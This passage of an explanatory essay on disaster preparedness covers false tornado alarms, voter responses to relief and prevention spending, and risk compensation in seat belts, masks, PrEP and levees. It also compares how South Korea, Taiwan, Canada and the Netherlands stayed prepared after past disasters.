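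Simmons and Sutter measured actual casualties instead of asking people what they would do, a major strength of their work. But they did not observe whether anyone ignored a warning. Forecasters may issue more false alarms in places where tornadoes are hard to predict, and those tornadoes may be deadlier for other reasons. A statistical model can allow for such differences only where researchers have measured them.

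Later surveys make the explanation less certain. In *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto reported on four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. About three-quarters of American tornado warnings are false alarms, but respondents thought the share was lower. Their estimates were unrelated to the actual share in their county, and that share did not predict whether they took shelter. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to protect themselves.

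An earlier survey by Joseph Trainor and colleagues (2015) found that people in counties with more false alarms were less likely to have taken protective action, which supports Simmons and Sutter. But these people generally did not realise that their county had more false alarms, so it is hard to see how distrust could have caused the difference.

Part of the confusion may come from how officials count false alarms. Until 2007 the National Weather Service usually issued tornado warnings for whole counties. If a tornado touched down at one end of a county, the warning counted as correct, even though a family at the other end had sat in the basement for nothing. The official ratio is a poor measure of how often a particular household has had a wasted warning.

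In an experiment, researchers can control how many false alarms each person receives. Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015) had participants decide each night whether to salt a town's roads against ice. A computer gave them advice, and its rate of false alarms differed between groups. A slightly lower rate made no significant difference to how often people followed the advice. They followed it more often, and made better decisions, when the forecast also gave the probability of freezing.

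False alarms probably do some harm, especially when they are very common, but the evidence for this is weaker than the evidence that purchases of flood insurance decline. Forecasters could reduce false alarms by issuing fewer warnings, but they would then miss more tornadoes, and Simmons and Sutter calculated that this would not save lives overall. Giving people the odds seems better, because someone told of a 30 percent chance of a tornado has less reason to feel deceived when none arrives.

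### What voters reward

Officials who remember past disasters still have to win elections. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, examined the five American presidential elections from 1988 to 2004. They recorded federal spending in each county on disaster relief and on preparedness, such as flood control, during the three years before each vote. They then tested whether the president's party did better where spending had gone up.

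Some counties always vote for one party, and some elections are bad for the president's party everywhere. Healy and Malhotra controlled for both, as well as for storm damage and the party's previous result in the county. Their estimate therefore relies on changes in a county's spending that differed from the national trend. It is correct if nothing else that affects votes changed in the same places at the same time. This is a strong assumption, because presidents also sent more relief to counties that already supported them. Controlling for the previous result should reduce that problem but perhaps not eliminate it.

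An increase in relief spending from $1 to $10 per person raised the vote share of the president's party by about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 of relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government spent about $3 billion a year on relief in this period and $195 million on preparedness.

Healy and Malhotra found little evidence that simple short-sightedness explains how voters respond to preparedness spending. Money spent in the year before an election won no more votes than money spent earlier in the term, and preparedness projects that began and ended within one presidency did no better than longer ones. Who received the money mattered much more. Voters rewarded relief paid directly to people, such as compensation to farmers for lost crops, but not relief spent on public work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 percent of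 preparedness spending went to individuals, so voters may fail to reward it simply because they prefer money they receive themselves. That share is too small to show whether they would reward a cheque for strengthening a roof.

Healy and Malhotra also estimated the return on preparedness spending by comparing later storm damage in counties that had received more or less of it over the previous two election cycles. Spending 1 percent more, about $6.7 million nationally, prevented an estimated $49 million of damage in the next cycle, or $7.37 for each dollar. The benefits continue beyond that cycle but shrink as flood walls and equipment wear out. After allowing for wear and interest, they estimated a total benefit of about $15 for each dollar.

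People who argue for more preparedness often cite this $15 figure, but it is quite uncertain. The margin of error implies a range of roughly $3 to $27. The figure is also an average over past projects, so if the government built the most useful flood defences first, the next dollar would prevent less damage than the average one did. On the other hand, the estimate counts only damage to property and crops, not any lives saved. Even the bottom of the range would justify more spending if the next projects were nearly as good as the earlier ones.

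### Do voters really dislike prevention?

Healy and Malhotra concluded that "voters seem interested only in the cure", but Gilens, Mendelberg and Short disagree in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* (2024). Their 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults found that 69 percent wanted the government to prioritize disaster prevention over relief, while 20 percent preferred relief. Majorities of Republicans and of people with little trust in government also put prevention first. A second survey in 2023, when COVID-19 was less prominent, gave similar results.

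Gilens and colleagues also asked people to imagine a governor running for re-election. Raising spending on prevention helped the governor 3.3 times as much as raising spending on relief, even though respondents read that the governor had increased taxes and cut other programmes to pay for it.

Supporting prevention is easy in a survey. The questionnaire defined prevention as spending ahead "to prevent a future disaster", which may have led people to assume that the spending would work. Real flood defences only reduce the risk, and voters have to take their value on trust. To check whether people vote the way they answer surveys, Gilens and colleagues found 11 state referendums on disaster preparedness that legislatures had put on general election ballots between 1990 and 2022. Voters approved 82 percent of them, compared with 75 percent of all such referendums. The sample is small, and legislatures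 may have held these votes just after disasters, but the results do not suggest that voters are hostile to prevention.

The two sets of findings can both be correct. Voters learn about the spending from a survey or a ballot paper, but in an ordinary election few of them know that the government has paid for a new drainage channel, so they can't reward the president for it. After a hurricane, by contrast, television crews film the relief effort, and people remember who sent the cheques.

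Project Impact, a federal programme, provides some support for this explanation. In the late 1990s it gave 57 communities grants of $500,000 or $1 million to prepare for disasters. It worked closely with local businesses and community leaders, so residents were more likely to notice it. Between 1996 and 2000, the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote was 1.9 percentage points more favourable to them in these counties than elsewhere. Healy and Malhotra call this only suggestive, because the chosen communities may have differed from others in ways that affected the vote.

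Politicians may also misjudge what voters want. Legislators typically think the public cares more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one, according to the 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, which summarises a 2022 study by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor. A legislator who believes this has little reason to publicise a flood defence, so voters do not hear about it.

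### Mistakes and incentives

Some of this behaviour comes from misjudging risk. An owner who cancels a flood policy because the river has been quiet for three years is making a mistake if the river is as dangerous as before. It is also a mistake to ignore a 1 percent yearly chance of a flood because it sounds small, since it means a 26 percent chance of at least one flood over a 30-year mortgage. Better information can help with such mistakes. Insurers could quote the 30-year figure, forecasters could give probabilities, and officials could explain how close a near miss came to disaster.

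Other people neglect preparation even though they understand the risk. For example, a governor with a four-year term might be considering a defence against a flood that has a 1 percent chance of happening each year. There is a 96 percent chance that no such flood will come before the term ends. Even with a more accurate forecast, the governor would still take all the criticism for the spending and probably see no benefit, while a successor might get the credit.

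Homeowners have similar reasons. Gallagher notes that flood insurance would cost most of them 30 to 40 percent more than the flood damage the government expects, because premiums also cover the cost of running the programme. A family short of money may reasonably decide to replace the car's worn tyres first, particularly if it expects some federal help after a flood. Choi, Diffenbaugh and Burke cite estimates that more than two-thirds of American properties exposed to flooding are uninsured. Some of their owners have misjudged the danger, but others have probably decided that insurance is not worth the price.

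Incentives can also lead to too much preparation, as Quiggin argued about Y2K. Managers knew when their systems might fail, and many expected to be in the same job then, whereas the governor's flood has no date and will probably happen under a later governor. This may partly explain why companies spent so freely on Y2K while California let its masks expire.

It is often unclear whether a government neglects outbreaks because it underestimates the danger or because it has good reason to put other problems first. Peter Sands, who led the working group on pandemic financing, described both situations at a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Overcoming Impediments to Achieving Greater Preparedness* (2019). He said people tend either to overreact to rare, severe risks or to underreact massively. He wanted finance ministries to include outbreaks in their ordinary economic forecasts, which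 would help ministers who underestimate the danger. For governments that have good reason to put malaria first, he suggested paying for laboratories and health workers that fight malaria every day and could also respond to a new outbreak. A minister could then defend the spending even if no outbreak came.

Rules and long contracts can help with both problems because they do not depend on people staying worried. Michel-Kerjan and colleagues propose flood insurance that lasts several years and stays with the house when it is sold. This would protect owners who forget the risk and owners who would rather spend the money elsewhere, though it would force some of the second group to buy cover they had sensibly turned down. Someone still has to enforce such rules. After a 1998 flood in northern Vermont, federal officials found that 84 percent of the affected homeowners in flood-prone areas had no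 flood insurance. The law had required 45 percent of these uninsured owners to buy it.

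## Does protection lead people to take more risk?

Protection can lose some of its value when people who feel safer take more risks, an effect called risk compensation. Researchers have argued about its size since 1975, when the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American car safety rules had not reduced road deaths. Most later studies of roads and medicine found that the added risk-taking offsets only part of the protection, and often they detected no offset. Flood defences are more worrying because they can attract thousands of new residents to places that could flood.

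### Peltzman's claim about car safety rules

In the mid to late 1960s, the US government required several safety features in new cars, including seat belts, padded dashboards and energy-absorbing steering columns, according to Econlib's *What the Peltzman Effect Is and Isn't*. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without such devices. Peltzman objected that these studies assumed people would drive safer cars the same way they had driven more dangerous ones.

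He used data from earlier years to estimate what the death rate would have been without the rules, compared this with the actual rate, and found no benefit. He called the offset "virtually complete" in his abstract, as quoted in LibreTexts' *Automobile Safety Regulation*. In his figures over time, the rules appeared to have saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents. A comparison between states did not show this pattern.

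The result depends heavily on the projection. If the rules cut deaths by 10 percent, a projection that was 10 percent too low would hide the whole benefit. In *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* (1976), an exchange with Peltzman, Joksch rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for predictions. In *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (1977), Robertson objected that Peltzman had used death rates that were too broad. Motorcycling was growing fast in the 1960s, so deaths among people outside cars would probably have risen even without the rules. When Robertson allowed for motorcycles and removed some measures he thought distorted the model, the rules appeared to have saved lives.

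Other economists got different answers from similar data. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some riskier driving, but the direct benefit of the safety devices was much larger. Garbacz (1985), in *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior*, found little or no riskier driving. Chirinko and Harper (1993), in *Buckle up or slow down?*, thought the effect was substantial but could not measure it precisely.

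In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, Peltzman called the paper "a primitive piece of work" and said he would ask a student who handed it in today to redo it. He still defends the basic idea and says his critics dispute only how large the effect is in particular cases.

### Partial offset, full offset and net harm

Suppose drivers in one region have 1,000 serious crashes a year, and one crash in ten kills the driver, so 100 drivers die. Seat belts then halve the chance of dying in a crash. If people drive as before, 50 drivers die. If they drive a little less carefully and crashes rise to 1,200, then 60 drivers die. This is a partial offset, because the extra crashes cancel a fifth of the benefit. If crashes double to 2,000, the offset is full, and 100 drivers die, as before the belts. If crashes rise to 2,400, then 120 drivers die, so the belts have led to a net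 increase in deaths.

The belts don't protect pedestrians. If one crash in 50 also kills a pedestrian, the region had a total of 120 deaths before the belts. Crashes would have to rise by only about 71 percent, instead of doubling, to bring the total back to 120.

Economic theory alone can't predict which outcome will occur. LibreTexts models a driver who enjoys driving hard but does not want to crash. How hard he can drive equals the safety of his car, S, multiplied by the accident risk he accepts, x. His satisfaction is (1 − x) × Sx. The best choice is x = 0.5 whatever the value of S, because a safer car raises his satisfaction by the same proportion at every level of risk. If his car becomes twice as safe, he drives twice as hard and his risk stays the same.

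This full offset comes from the formula, and a driver with different preferences would keep some of the extra safety. The psychologist Gerald Wilde argued that real people adjust their behaviour to keep their risk near a fixed target, a theory he called risk homeostasis. This is a much stronger claim than risk compensation, which can be partial.

### What happened after seat belt laws

From the end of 1984, American states began requiring seat belts, each at a different time, which gave researchers a better test than Peltzman had. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, tracked belt use and road deaths in every state from 1983 to 1997. They looked separately at deaths among pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, whom a seat belt cannot protect. If belts make drivers careless, more of these people should die as belt use rises.

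A simple comparison of states does show this, but danger could be causing the belt use, because people are more likely to wear a belt where the roads are dangerous. So Cohen and Einav used only the changes in belt use that followed new laws. Laws that let police stop drivers just for not wearing a belt raised belt use by about 22 percentage points. Weaker laws, which let police fine only drivers they had stopped for something else, raised it by about 11. Deaths inside cars fell, and deaths outside them did not change significantly.

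The estimates are still consistent with a partial offset. In one of Cohen and Einav's two main calculations, raising belt use from 68 to 90 percent would save about 3,000 people in cars each year. The margin of error in the same calculation includes up to roughly 1,200 extra deaths among people outside cars. A full offset is therefore very unlikely, but extra deaths could plausibly cancel a quarter of the benefit.

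Looking at pedestrian deaths also misses some reckless driving, such as when a driver takes a country bend too fast and hits a tree, killing nobody outside the car. Cohen and Einav therefore checked the number of accidents and again found no significant link with belt use, although they had data for only 17 states and police do not record every crash. They also found that belts saved far fewer lives than the government had predicted for the same increase in use, about 5,500 a year. Riskier driving could explain part of the gap. Another possible explanation is that careful people are the first to obey a new law, and they were less likely to crash anyway.

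*Mandatory Seatbelt Laws and Traffic Fatalities* (Anderson, Liang and Sabia, 2022) repeated the analysis with data up to 2019. It found that the stricter laws cut deaths inside cars by 5 to 9 percent, and most of its tests found no effect on people outside. But three of the four versions that gave more weight to more populous states showed more deaths outside cars after a state moved from a weaker law to a stricter one. A small offset may therefore exist in some places, though the laws clearly saved lives.

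### Masks and HIV prevention drugs

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, the World Health Organization warned that wearing medical masks unnecessarily could give people a false sense of security. Mantzari, Rubin and Marteau (2020), in *Is risk compensation threatening public health in the covid-19 pandemic?*, looked for evidence of this in six earlier trials covering about 2,000 households, student residences and pilgrims' tents. People who received masks did not wash their hands less often, and in two trials they reported washing them more. Mantzari and colleagues also cited reviews that found little or no sign of riskier behaviour among cyclists and skiers who wore helmets. Women and girls vaccinated against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer, were less likely than others to have unprotected sex.

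They concluded that risk compensation was a dead horse that "now needs burying". That was premature, because none of the six trials had set out to study risk compensation or measured how close people stood to each other. *Effect of face-covering use on adherence to other COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Millest, Saeed and colleagues, 2024) later reviewed 47 papers from the pandemic and found no consistent evidence either way. In 10 of 13 laboratory experiments, people chose to stand closer to someone in a mask, but in five of six field experiments they stood at least as far away as before. The field results are probably a better guide, because most laboratory participants were choosing their distance from a figure on a screen, which could not infect them.

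A large experiment on the streets of Paris did find an effect. In *People interact closer when a face mask is worn*, Aranguren, Cartaud and colleagues (2023) sent researchers to ask more than 4,500 pedestrians for directions, sometimes wearing a mask and sometimes not. Pedestrians stood between 1 and 4 centimetres closer when the researcher wore a mask. The team then calculated infection risk under deliberately harsh assumptions, in which the mask only halved the risk and people moved 15 centimetres closer. Even then, people were safer with the mask than without it.

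Masks may have a larger effect on whether people go out at all. Yan, Bayham and colleagues (2021) reported in *Risk compensation and face mask mandates during the COVID-19 pandemic* that Americans spent 11 to 24 fewer minutes at home on average after their state or county ordered them to wear masks, and went to restaurants more often. Diners take their masks off to eat, so the extra visits could have cancelled some of the masks' benefit. Yan and colleagues could not tell whether infections rose or fell overall. Of ten studies of this kind in the review by Millest and colleagues, five found that people went out more under mask rules, four found no change and one found that they went out less.

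HIV prevention offers a clearer test, because people who feel protected have an obvious reason to change their behaviour. Pre-exposure prophylaxis, or PrEP, is a drug that people take to avoid catching HIV. It does not prevent other sexually transmitted infections, so a rise in those infections can be a sign that people are using fewer condoms. Mantzari and colleagues relied on trials that found no significant rise. In the two trials that reported all bacterial infections together, people offered PrEP had an estimated 14 percent more infections, with a range from 3 percent fewer to 34 percent more.

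Many of the early trials gave some participants a placebo, which makes them a poor test of risk compensation. *The Context of Sexual Risk Behaviour* points out that participants in these trials did not know whether they were taking PrEP, or whether it worked, so they had little reason to be less careful. People who take PrEP outside a trial know both. *PrEP Use Among Female Sex Workers* describes a review of 16 studies of men who have sex with men, all of whom knew they were taking PrEP. Most of the studies found more sex without condoms, or more infections, but the sex workers in the new study showed no such change.

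Some of the extra infections may reflect better testing. *Low use of condom and high STI incidence* describes 110 PrEP users at a Madrid clinic who were tested every three months. They used condoms less over two years and had many infections, but the study had no comparison group, and frequent tests find infections that would otherwise go unnoticed.

The PROUD trial in England avoided both problems. Sheena McCormack and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* in 2016 that they had given PrEP immediately to about half of 544 participants, nearly all of them gay or bisexual men, and asked the rest to wait a year. Everyone knew which group they were in. Three people in the first group caught HIV, compared with 20 in the second, a reduction of 86 percent after allowing for the time each person spent in the trial. Other infections were about equally common in both groups, although some men on PrEP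 seemed to take more risks. Any increase in risk-taking offset little of the protection against HIV.

### Building behind levees

Drivers and patients decide how much risk to take with a danger they already face, whereas the levee effect brings people into a danger they would otherwise have avoided. The American geographer Gilbert White described this effect in *Human Adjustment to Floods* (1945), where he wrote that flood losses are "largely acts of man". He thought the government relied too much on levees and did too little to control building on flood plains, though he did not oppose levees themselves. In 1958 White and his colleagues reported that American cities were still expanding onto their flood plains after two decades of heavy federal spending on flood control.

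New Orleans is the best-known example. After Hurricane Betsy flooded the city in 1965, Congress approved a stronger system of levees. According to the planning scholar Raymond Burby, writing in 2006, the Army Corps of Engineers expected 79 percent of the project's benefits to come from new development that the levees would make possible, and only 21 percent from protecting existing development. The government had therefore foreseen the extra building and counted it as a reason to go ahead. Developers built large suburbs on low ground in the east of the city, and Hurricane Katrina later flooded them.

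A comparison across the United States suggests that New Orleans was not unusual. Meng Ding and colleagues reported in *Nature Sustainability* in 2023 that construction on flood plains sped up after levees were built, and by more than in the surrounding counties. They also found that the effect had weakened in recent decades, perhaps partly because of federal flood insurance and the building rules that come with it. If the rules are strict enough, a levee can therefore protect a town without the land behind it filling with houses.

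The two banks of the Jamuna River in Bangladesh have had different levels of flood protection since the 1960s. Md Ruknul Ferdous and colleagues (2020) found that population density had grown more in the better-protected areas. During the floods of 2017, death rates were lower in the areas with less protection, possibly because people there were used to floods and knew what to do, though one flood is limited evidence for that explanation.

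These studies can't fully separate cause from effect. Governments tend to build levees where land is valuable and towns are already growing, so some of the houses would have gone up anyway. Computer models can vary the protection and keep everything else the same. In *The safe development paradox* (2020), Toon Haer and colleagues simulated river floods in the European Union, with governments that decide whether to strengthen dikes and households that respond. Unlike ordinary flood forecasts, the model includes people moving to protected areas and households behind a good dike having less reason to protect their own homes, for example by fitting flood barriers.

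A calculation with invented numbers shows how the two effects combine. A river town has 1,000 houses on its flood plain. The river floods once every ten years on average, and each flood does $50,000 of damage to each house.

| | Houses | Average time between floods | Damage per house | Cost of one flood | Average cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No levee | 1,000 | 10 years | $50,000 | $50 million | $5 million |
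| New levee | 1,000 | 100 years | $50,000 | $50 million | $0.5 million |
| After new building | 5,000 | 100 years | $50,000 | $250 million | $2.5 million |
| Households also stop preparing | 5,000 | 100 years | $100,000 | $500 million | $5 million |

In the last row, the town's average yearly loss is back to its original level, and each flood, though rarer, costs ten times as much as before. Yet nobody in the town has been reckless. The yearly chance of a flood has fallen from 10 percent to 1 percent, and the average loss per household from $5,000 a year to $1,000. A family that can save $3,000 a year by living there instead of on higher ground is making a sensible choice.

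Collective exposure, the total that one flood could destroy, grows because thousands of families make the same sensible choice. Their houses would all flood on the same day, and there would be too few boats, shelters and builders for everyone. A family choosing a house has no reason to consider this, because its own arrival makes almost no difference. An average loss of $5 million does not mean that the levee was a mistake, since the calculation leaves out the benefit of the 4,000 new homes, but the town has to plan for a much larger disaster than before.

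### Can a stopgap weaken support for a lasting fix?

Governments may relax in a similar way when a temporary measure makes a problem seem less urgent. Researchers have studied this possibility most closely in the debate over solar geoengineering. This proposal would cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space, for example by spraying tiny particles into the upper atmosphere, but it would not remove the carbon dioxide that causes the warming. The climate scientist Tom Wigley argued in *Science* in 2006 that combining solar geoengineering with emissions cuts could give countries more time to solve the economic and technical problems of making those cuts.

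Frederike Neuber and Konrad Ott, in *The Buying Time Argument within the Solar Radiation Management Discourse* (2020), argue that the case for using solar radiation management as a stopgap holds only if countries also cut emissions quickly. Otherwise, countries would have to spray more particles every year to hold the temperature steady. If they ever stopped suddenly, much of the warming that the spraying had masked would arrive within a few years.

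Critics fear that the prospect of geoengineering will weaken support for cutting emissions. Experiments on the public have mostly not shown this effect. Christine Merk and colleagues (2016) gave more than 650 people in Germany a chance to pay to reduce carbon emissions. Those who had learned about geoengineering paid for larger reductions than those who had not, apparently because they saw the technology as a threat. In a British survey experiment published the same year, Malcolm Fairbrother found that learning about geoengineering had little or no effect on people's willingness to pay taxes on pollution.

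In the strongest test so far, Philipp Schoenegger and Kian Mintz-Woo (2024) ran an experiment with 2,284 Americans. They measured donations of real money to climate charities, clicks on petitions and support for a carbon tax. Information about geoengineering made no significant difference, and the sample was large enough that a sizeable effect is unlikely.

A less frightening stopgap may do more to reduce support for stronger policies. David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein (2019) asked people about a carbon tax and offered some of them a second policy, which would automatically enrol households in green electricity plans. In six experiments, including one with people involved in policymaking, offering this second policy reduced support for the tax. The effect disappeared when the researchers told participants how little it would achieve. Hearing about spraying the upper atmosphere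 may convince people that the climate is in serious trouble, but a change of electricity plan sounds like a painless solution.

None of these experiments can settle what governments would do. Participants usually read a short text and answer questions within minutes, while the critics worry about decades of lobbying by fossil fuel companies. A finance minister might also find it easier to delay an unpopular tax if scientists could hold down the temperature, whatever the public thought.

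Expecting others to become complacent can also do harm. Talbot Andrews, Andrew Delton and Reuben Kline (2022) had groups play a game about preventing a climate disaster. One player, the leader, decided whether to use geoengineering, and the others decided how much to contribute to cutting emissions. The others kept contributing when the leader used geoengineering, but leaders expected them to stop and so avoided using it, which left everyone worse off.

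### When the offset is larger

James Hedlund, a former US road safety official, argued in *Injury Prevention* in 2000 that people are more likely to respond to a safety measure by taking more risk if they notice the measure and have a reason to change their behaviour. Later evidence broadly fits his argument, though most of it comes from comparing studies of very different things.

Drivers can feel anti-lock brakes working but rarely think about a padded dashboard. Aschenbrenner and Biehl (1994) reported that Munich taxi drivers with anti-lock brakes drove more aggressively than those without them and had about as many accidents. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) studied individual drivers in Washington State because most earlier research had relied on national or state totals. They found that airbags and anti-lock brakes did not significantly reduce collisions or injuries, and suggested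 that drivers had used the extra safety to travel faster.

People may sometimes take more risk without noticing that they are protected. In Gamble and Walker's *Wearing a Bicycle Helmet Can Increase Risk Taking and Sensation Seeking* (2016), participants took more risks in a laboratory task when they wore an eye-tracking device attached to a helmet instead of a baseball cap, even though the helmet could not protect them from anything in the task. But this is one laboratory result, and the reviews of helmets found little sign of riskier cycling or skiing.

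The reward for taking extra risk probably matters more. A racing driver who brakes later may win. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers' behavior fully offset the benefit of safer cars between 1963 and 1973, as the number of driver casualties stayed about the same. A pedestrian in Paris gained nothing by standing a few centimetres closer to a masked stranger. Flat land near a river is often cheap to build on and close to jobs, so a levee gives developers and families a strong reason to move in.

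The offset is also likely to be larger when other people bear the losses. A driver who speeds because he trusts his seat belt gets home earlier, but pedestrians bear part of the added risk. In the United States, a town council decides how many houses to allow behind a levee and collects property tax on each one. If the levee fails, federal taxpayers pay for much of the relief and rebuilding, so the council has little reason to reject new houses.

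## When has a warning led to lasting preparedness?

Some places have prepared after a disaster and stayed prepared until the next one. South Korea and Taiwan were testing and isolating people within weeks of the first news of COVID-19. The Netherlands has kept the sea out since the flood of 1953, and cyclones in Bangladesh kill far fewer people than they did in 1970. Neglect is therefore not inevitable, but most of these places only partly avoided it, and their success is harder to explain.

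### South Korea after MERS

In May 2015 a businessman came back to South Korea from the Middle East with MERS and visited several hospitals before anyone diagnosed him. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38. Korean law did not yet list MERS as an infectious disease, according to *Infectious disease-related laws*, and at first only the national disease control agency tested for it. *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea* (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025) reports that hospitals and private laboratories began testing in early June but had no approved kits, so they had to use products sold only for research.

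Parliament then gave the agency more authority, including the power to trace patients through their phones and card payments and to publish where they had been. Other changes included paid leave for people in quarantine and 30 outbreak investigators at the health ministry, according to *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea* (Shin and Ki, 2026). Regulators also gained a procedure for approving test kits quickly in an emergency. The budget for infectious diseases rose from $58 million to $135 million in 2016, with about half going to research and development, and kept growing until 2020, according to *Steering the Private Sector in COVID-19 Diagnostic Test Kit Development* (Lee, 2020).

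South Korea's disease control agency set up a laboratory task force for unknown diseases in 2018. On 17 December 2019 the task force held an exercise about a new coronavirus and concluded that it needed a test for coronaviruses of any kind, as Kim, Kang and colleagues recount in *Early Laboratory Preparedness of the Korea Disease Control and Prevention Agency*. Two weeks later China reported the outbreak in Wuhan. The task force assembled this test from published methods and used it to find the country's first case on 20 January 2020. The choice of a coronavirus for the exercise was lucky, but The Japan Times (2022) reported that health officials held these exercises every quarter.

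Practice also sped up the approval of test kits. Korea took about 60 days to approve kits and bring in private laboratories when it first used the emergency procedure, for Zika in 2016, but only 10 days in 2020. Forty-seven medical institutions began testing on 7 February, eleven days before the agency reported the first case in a large cluster at a church in Daegu, and by early March the country could run about 20,000 tests a day. New cases peaked at 909 on 29 February and then fell without a national lockdown. By the end of the year Korea had reported fewer than 20 deaths per million people, compared with more than 1,000 in the UK.

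The United States also had an emergency approval law, and it approved its first COVID-19 test on the same day as Korea, 4 February. But the first American kits were faulty, and until the end of the month hospital laboratories needed federal approval to use their own tests. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, traces the difference to what each country had feared. Congress wrote the American law after the anthrax letters of 2001, mainly to get drugs and vaccines to people quickly, whereas Korea wrote its law to find infected people. Less than a year later, the United States began vaccinating more than two months before Korea, whose regulators could not use their emergency procedure for vaccines because it covered only medical devices. Late orders probably also contributed to Korea's delay.

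Korea was much less ready to treat patients than to test them. Doctors writing in *COVID-19 in South Korea* complained that specialised infectious disease hospitals had not been built since MERS. When intensive care beds ran short, the government paid hospitals up to ten times the normal price for facilities, according to *Public Health Financing and Responses to COVID-19* (Park, Sim and colleagues, 2022).

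### Taiwan and Canada after SARS

COVID-19 reached Korea less than five years after MERS, so Korea is a fairly easy test of whether preparedness lasts. Some researchers call the loss of caution after a disaster "atrophy of vigilance". They expect it to start within a year or two and to be well advanced within ten. Witek and Schwartz (2022), in *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*, think MERS was too recent for Koreans to have relaxed. They also credit Koreans' trust in authority and sense of community. These traits may have helped people follow the rules, but Korea had much the same culture in 2015, when it handled MERS badly.

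Taiwan had to stay prepared for nearly 17 years. Canada is a useful comparison because both had SARS outbreaks of similar size in 2003. Taiwan had 346 cases and 37 deaths, and Toronto had 374 cases and 44 deaths.

After SARS, Taiwan changed its law to require the central government, local health authorities and hospitals each to keep a minimum stock of masks and other protective equipment. The law also allowed for a single command centre during an epidemic. A permanent base for the centre opened in January 2005, according to *The National Health Command Center*, by Taiwan's Ministry of Health and Welfare. A network of hospitals for dangerous infections, set up in 2003, went into action for H1N1 and again for Ebola, according to *Taiwan's Experience in Hospital Preparedness and Response for Emerging Infectious Diseases*, by Kao, Ko and colleagues.

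On 31 December 2019, the day China reported the Wuhan outbreak to WHO, Taiwan began health checks on flights from the city (*Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* covers the first weeks of the response). *Maintaining mask stockpiles in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Chiang, Chiang and Chiang, 2020) reports that Taiwan had 44 million surgical masks and 1.93 million N95s before its first case. That was fewer than two surgical masks per person, so the reserve could cover only the start of the outbreak. The government banned exports and took over the output of mask factories, and by April Taiwan had a surplus. *Enhancing Data Linkage to Break the Chain of COVID-19 Spread* reports that Taiwan had recorded seven COVID-19 deaths by the end of November 2020.

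Canada started out similarly, founding a national public health agency after SARS and building up stockpiles. It already had a network that scanned the world for signs of outbreaks and issued about 1,500 warnings in a decade. But the government later took control of the agency's staff and budget away from its chief doctor, and in late 2018 officials told the warning network to concentrate on domestic matters. Annual spending on warehouse leases for the stockpile fell from $7.7 million to $2.5 million over about nine years. In 2019 the agency closed a warehouse and threw away 2 million expired N95s, about as many as Taiwan had in its national reserve. Taiwan had a legal minimum to aim for, but a 2010 audit cited by Witek and Schwartz found that Canadian officials were unsure what their stockpile contained and bought whatever the available money allowed.

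Besides its law, Taiwan differed in its geography. It is close to China, which gives it good reason to watch for outbreaks there, and it is an island that could close its borders. Masks and a command centre also don't fully explain why Taiwan had only seven deaths. *We should learn from the Asia–Pacific responses to COVID-19* cites modelling in which finding and isolating cases would not have been enough without measures that applied to everyone. Taiwan was slow to obtain vaccines, which had played no part in stopping SARS. When a large outbreak began in May 2021, only about 1 percent of people had received a dose, and around 800 people died over the next few months.

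### Dutch flood defences

On the night of 31 January 1953, a North Sea storm broke the dikes in the southwestern Netherlands, and the flood killed 1,836 people. The government appointed a commission within weeks. Over the following decades, engineers closed off most of the sea inlets in the southwest with dams and movable barriers. The last big barrier, near Rotterdam, opened in 1997. In December 2013 one of the highest storm surges since 1953 reached the coast, and the main sea defences held. This is good evidence that the works were useful, but the commission had wanted the most populated area to withstand a storm expected once in 10,000 years, and no storm close to that severe has happened.

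Dutch funding for flood protection is unusually steady. Regional water boards, which date from the Middle Ages, tax residents directly and spend much of the money on dikes. Since 2012 the Delta Act has also required a national flood and water plan every year, an official to direct it and a fund to help pay for it. The fund will average more than €1.25 billion a year until 2037, according to the Delta Programme's *What does the Delta Act cover?*, and almost 45 percent of that is for management, maintenance and overheads. Parliament still approves the fund's budget each year, but the spending is planned so far ahead that a cut is hard to hide, a protection that California's mobile hospitals lacked.

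The act came from a committee that the government set up in 2007 "not because a disaster has occurred, but rather to avoid it", as quoted by the Centre for Public Impact, though Hurricane Katrina had reminded the Dutch of the risk of flooding two years earlier.

Since 2017 Dutch law has set a safety standard for each stretch of the main flood defences, which the authorities must meet by 2050. The aim is for nobody behind the dikes to have more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying in a flood in any year. The first national inspection, completed in 2022, found that most of the main defences fell short. The Delta Programme (2024) put the share of people with the basic level of protection at 80 percent in 2020 and expected it to reach only 82 percent by 2029. NL Times' *Netherlands needs up to €33 billion to shore up flood defenses* (2023) put the cost of the work at €15.7 billion to €32.9 billion,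 while the government had set aside €12.6 billion. In September 2026 the official in charge of the programme said yearly spending on water would have to double, according to IamExpat's *22bn euros is bare minimum for Dutch flood safety, report warns*.

So even the Dutch are behind on their own plans. But the standards are stricter than before, and the required inspection revealed the shortfall almost three decades before the deadline. Canada, by contrast, learned how poor its mask reserve was when doctors were already reusing masks.

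### Cyclone warnings and shelters in Bangladesh

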